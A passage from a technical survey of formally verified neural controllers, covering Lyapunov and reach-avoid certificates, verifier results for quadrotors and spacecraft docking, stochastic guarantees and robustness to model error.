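Part of the later progress came from verifying a weaker condition. Earlier methods required $V$ to fall throughout a box, then certified the largest set $\{V\le c\}$ that fitted inside. Yang and colleagues require only that, wherever $V<\rho$ in the box, $V$ falls and the next state is still in the box. The certified region is the part of the box where $V<\rho$, and it may touch the sides. For a system that shrinks both of its variables by 10 per cent per step, with $V=\|x\|^2$ and a box from −1 to 1 in each variable,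 the old rule certifies a disc of area 3.14 and the new one certifies the whole square, of area 4. The change matters more in larger systems. For a six-variable quadrotor, a quick search during training could always find violations of the old rule.

The same work gave the first formal guarantees for neural controllers that cannot observe the full state, a setting called output feedback. One test was a quadrotor that had to hold its height using six distance readings from a lidar sensor. A second network, the observer, estimates the state from the readings:

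$$\hat x_{t+1}=f(\hat x_t,u_t)+\phi(\hat x_t,\,y_t-g(\hat x_t))-\phi(\hat x_t,\,0).$$

Here $y_t$ is the actual reading and $g(\hat x_t)$ is the reading the estimate implies. If the estimate is exactly right, the last two terms cancel and the estimate stays right. The proof must also cover wrong estimates, so the verifier treats the estimation error as part of the state, which raises the number of relevant variables for the quadrotor from four to eight. The proof also needs a model of the sensor, and it assumes that only the starting conditions are uncertain, so it does not cover noisy readings.

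*Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2024) trains networks to be easier to verify. Its loss penalises the guaranteed upper bound on the violation in each piece of the box, and training splits the pieces whose bound is still positive. After training, α,β-CROWN starts from the resulting pieces instead of the undivided box.

| System | State variables | Yang and colleagues: time, certified volume | Shi and colleagues: time, certified volume |
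|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, strong motor | 2 | 33 s, 239 | 1.8 s, 505 |
| Pole on a cart | 4 | – | 2.7 s, 1.35 |
| Planar aircraft | 6 | – | 16 s, 47 |
| Quadrotor, full state | 6 | 1.1 h, 3.3 | 49 s, 54 |
| Quadrotor, lidar only | 8 | 8.9 h, 6.7 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.8 h, 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ |

The times are for verification alone, and training the last system took another two hours. Its certified volume grew 164-fold, which in eight dimensions makes the region about 1.9 times as wide in each direction. The region still fills only 0.1 per cent of the box. The final check went through 2.7 billion pieces. Without the pieces from training, the verifier had not finished after 12 hours.

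Shi and colleagues say that a system may have too many dimensions for the method. The humanoid robot in the reachability experiments has 37 degrees of freedom, each with a position and a velocity.

### When zero loss is a proof

The method of Shi and colleagues needed a final check because training stopped with between 0.0007 and 6 per cent of the pieces unproved, and the verifier had to split those further. If the guaranteed bound were at most zero on every piece, the check would be unnecessary, since the pieces together cover the box.

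The set-based method of Kranzlmüller and colleagues does reach a loss of zero, and its result needs no later check. It is less clear whether this would work for a trained policy, because none of the 13 test systems contains a policy network, and the certificates in the architecture comparison had at most about ten neurons. Larger certificates were not reliably better. On a linear system with four state variables, the simplest network succeeded in every run, while the deepest succeeded in only 30 to 50 per cent, depending on how finely the method divided the region. A policy network inside $f$ would add another set of bounds to the calculation, and looser bounds make a loss of zero harder to reach.

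### Docking a spacecraft

The controllers in the table above were trained together with their certificates, without reinforcement learning. Mandal and colleagues started from a policy trained with PPO. It uses thrusters of up to 1 newton to steer one spacecraft towards another, and must stay below a speed limit that tightens as the two get closer. Training gave erratic results. In 4,000 simulated runs, a policy with two layers of 16 units always docked but stayed safe only 30 per cent of the time. The safe share was 5 per cent with layers of 32 units and 100 per cent with layers of 64.

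They certify docking and safety with a single function that has to satisfy

$$\begin{aligned}
V(x)&\le\beta &&\text{on starting states},\\
V(x)&\ge\alpha &&\text{on forbidden states},\\
V(x)-V(f(x,\pi(x)))&\ge\varepsilon &&\text{outside the goal, wherever } V(x)\le\beta,
\end{aligned}$$

with $\alpha>\beta$ and $\varepsilon>0$. A run starts with $V\le\beta$ and $V$ only falls, so it never reaches $\alpha$. Since $V$ also has a lower limit, it cannot fall forever, and the run has to end in the goal. The conditions promise nothing about what happens after that.

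The time bound on guaranteed arrival can be very loose. Mandal and colleagues used $\beta=1$ and $\varepsilon=10^{-7}$. If $V$ could fall from 1 to 0 on the way, the bound would be ten million steps, although simulated dockings usually took 50 to 60.

Mandal and colleagues then retrained the policy together with the certificate in a learner-verifier loop, with Marabou as the verifier. Whenever Marabou found a counterexample, the learner added several nearby points to the data.

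The verified policy is therefore a retrained version of the one reinforcement learning produced. The proof covers docking and safety, but not how much of the original reward the policy still earns.

In this form, the loop produced only one verified certificate in 25 trials of up to 12 hours each, and that was for the smallest starting region. Two changes made it practical. The first, filtering, fixes the value of $V$ at −10 in the goal and 1.2 on forbidden states, whatever the network outputs there. The condition on forbidden states then holds automatically, and any step into the goal counts as a sufficient decrease.

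Composition splits the task among several controllers. The first brings the spacecraft to the goal from nearby. The next starts farther out and brings the spacecraft into the region already certified for the first. At run time, a simple rule switches from the outer controllers to the inner ones.

| Starting positions (each coordinate) | Certificates in the chain | Fastest and slowest total time | Successful trials |
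|---|---|---|---|
| Within 2 m | 1 | 1.2 h, 2.3 h | 5 of 5 |
| Within 3 m | 1 | 1.0 h, 2.7 h | 2 of 5 |
| Within 3 m | 2 | 2.4 h, 2.9 h | 5 of 5 |
| Within 5 m | 3 | 2.0 h, 3.3 h | 5 of 5 |
| Within 11 m | 5 | 5.7 h, 9.1 h | 5 of 5 |

A single filtered certificate never succeeded beyond 3 metres, so composition extends the method's range. The times make composition look somewhat faster than it typically is, because each chain builds on the fastest of five trials at the earlier stages. Someone also has to choose the intermediate regions, and Mandal and colleagues leave a general rule for choosing them to future work.

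### Guarantees for random dynamics

If random disturbances act on the system, $V$ may rise on an unlucky step even under a good policy. Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees*, therefore introduced a certificate that has to fall only on average, the reach-avoid supermartingale. For a required probability $p$, the conditions are

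$$\begin{aligned}
V(x)&\ge0 &&\text{everywhere},\\
V(x)&\le1 &&\text{on starting states},\\
V(x)&\ge\tfrac1{1-p} &&\text{on forbidden states},\\
\mathbb E[V(x')]&\le V(x)-\varepsilon &&\text{outside the goal, wherever } V(x)\le\tfrac1{1-p}.
\end{aligned}$$

For $p=0.95$, $V$ starts at 1 or below and is at least 20 on forbidden states. By Ville's inequality, $V$ has at most a 5 per cent chance of ever reaching 20. Because $V$ steadily decreases on average, the system cannot wander forever, so it reaches the goal safely with probability at least 95 per cent. Wu and colleagues considered guarantees without a time limit infeasible for a black box. This guarantee is possible because the method uses a model with the information a black box lacks, including the distribution of the disturbances.

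The verifier checks that $V$ decreases on average at each state on a grid. It computes an upper bound on the expected next value of $V$ by dividing the possible disturbances into cells and using the highest $V$ that each cell can lead to. To cover the states between grid points, it requires the same extra decrease as the Gaussian-process method of Berkenkamp and colleagues, so the number of grid states again grows steeply with dimension.

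High probabilities require an even finer grid. For $p=0.999999$, $V$ has to rise from 1 to a million. If the starting and forbidden states are 0.5 apart, its slope must reach about two million somewhere between them, compared with 38 for $p=0.95$. *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates* (Badings, Koops and colleagues, 2025) works with the logarithm of $V$ instead. The logarithm only has to rise from 0 to 13.8, so a slope of 28 is enough. The margin between grid states then becomes a percentage of $V$, which suits a function that is small in most places and very large near the forbidden set.

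Researchers can use the same certificate to train a policy from scratch, check a fixed one, or repair one that fails the check. Žikelić and colleagues tested their method on three reinforcement-learning tasks.

### How wrong the model may be

A proof can also allow for errors in the model itself. Wang, Wu and Singh (2026), in *Formal Synthesis of Certifiably Robust Neural Lyapunov-Barrier Certificates*, keep the conditions of Mandal and colleagues but require the decrease for every state near the predicted one:

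$$V(x)-V(y)\ge\varepsilon\qquad\text{for all } y \text{ within } \delta \text{ of } f(x,\pi(x)).$$

The system then reaches its goal safely as long as each real next state lies within $\delta$ of the model's prediction, whatever the cause of the difference. If $V$ falls by at least $\varepsilon_r$ on the model and has Lipschitz constant $L$, this guarantee holds for any $\delta$ below $\varepsilon_r/L$, so a larger decrease or a smaller Lipschitz constant allows a larger error.

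Wang and colleagues tried three ways of training for this. One searches for the worst nearby state and trains on it, another adds $L\delta$ to the required decrease, and the third limits $L$ directly. Marabou then found the largest $\delta$ that it could prove. These are the averages over five training runs:

| Training method | Pendulum | Spacecraft |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0042 | 0.0086 |
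| Worst nearby state | 0.0081 | 0.0124 |
| Larger required decrease | 0.0062 | 0.0154 |
| Limit on $L$ | 0.0072 | 0.0163 |

The paper's headline improvement in tolerance is 460 per cent on the pendulum, from 0.0015 to 0.0084. In the five-run averages, however, the best method does not quite double the tolerance on either system.

Checking $V$ directly proves far more than using the formula. With $L$ limited to 3 and a required decrease of 0.005, the formula gives a maximum $\delta$ of only about 0.0012 for the pendulum, because it assumes the worst-case slope everywhere.

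The spacecraft's tolerance is much larger than the pendulum's, relative to how much each controller can change the velocity in one step. The spacecraft weighs 12 kilograms, so full thrust changes its speed by 0.083 metres per second in each one-second step. Its tolerance of 0.0163 covers thrusters almost 20 per cent weaker than in the model, if nothing else is wrong. The pendulum's motor can change the angular velocity by 8 radians per second in one step, about a thousand times the tolerance of 0.0081. Gravity has a smaller effect, 0.22 per step at an angle of 0.3, but a 4 per cent error in that term alone would still exceed the tolerance.

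Limiting $L$ makes training harder. When Wang and colleagues lowered the limit for the spacecraft certificate from 1 to 0.8, training did not converge within 12 hours. Tolerance to disturbances also varies with the training method. Under worst-case disturbances of 0.05, the spacecraft succeeded 83 per cent of the time with the limit on $L$, 34 per cent with ordinary training, and 17 per cent after training on the worst nearby states.

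### A proof about a model, and the machine

A proof about the model $f$ does not cover the ways a real machine departs from it, such as worn bearings, bending structures and drifting sensors. This limitation is most serious for the systems that led people to reinforcement learning. For a legged robot, the model is least reliable when a foot strikes the ground, and an accurate model would have too many variables for today's verifiers.

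The verification code can also be wrong. Yang and colleagues found that the 2023 implementation skipped parts of the region when it checked the planar aircraft. After they corrected the error, training no longer produced a certificate for that system. Proof checkers can reduce this risk because people have to trust only a small core program. *LLM2Cert* (2026) uses language models to write certificates and verifies them with constraint solvers and Lean, a proof checker.

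A proof does rule out failures that have nothing to do with the model's accuracy. In tests by Wang and colleagues, controllers trained in the ordinary way had a success rate of 100 per cent from 10,000 starting states on both systems under random disturbances of up to 0.05. Worst-case disturbances of 0.03 then cut the spacecraft's success rate to 41 per cent. More random simulation would probably have missed this, while a proof with a stated $\delta$ covers the worst case by definition.

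Engineers can also check the error bound by running the machine and comparing each observed state with the prediction. The plain test then bounds how often a run will contain an error larger than $\delta$. As with certificates learned from data, the same runs could have tested docking directly and given an equally good bound. But a prediction error can appear many steps before a collision, so a monitor that detects it may leave time to stop. For the spacecraft, the monitor would have to raise an alarm at a position error of about 1.6 centimetres in one second.

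The proof is therefore most useful when the physics is simple and well understood but the controller is opaque. One example is orbital motion near another spacecraft, which a short set of linear equations describes well.
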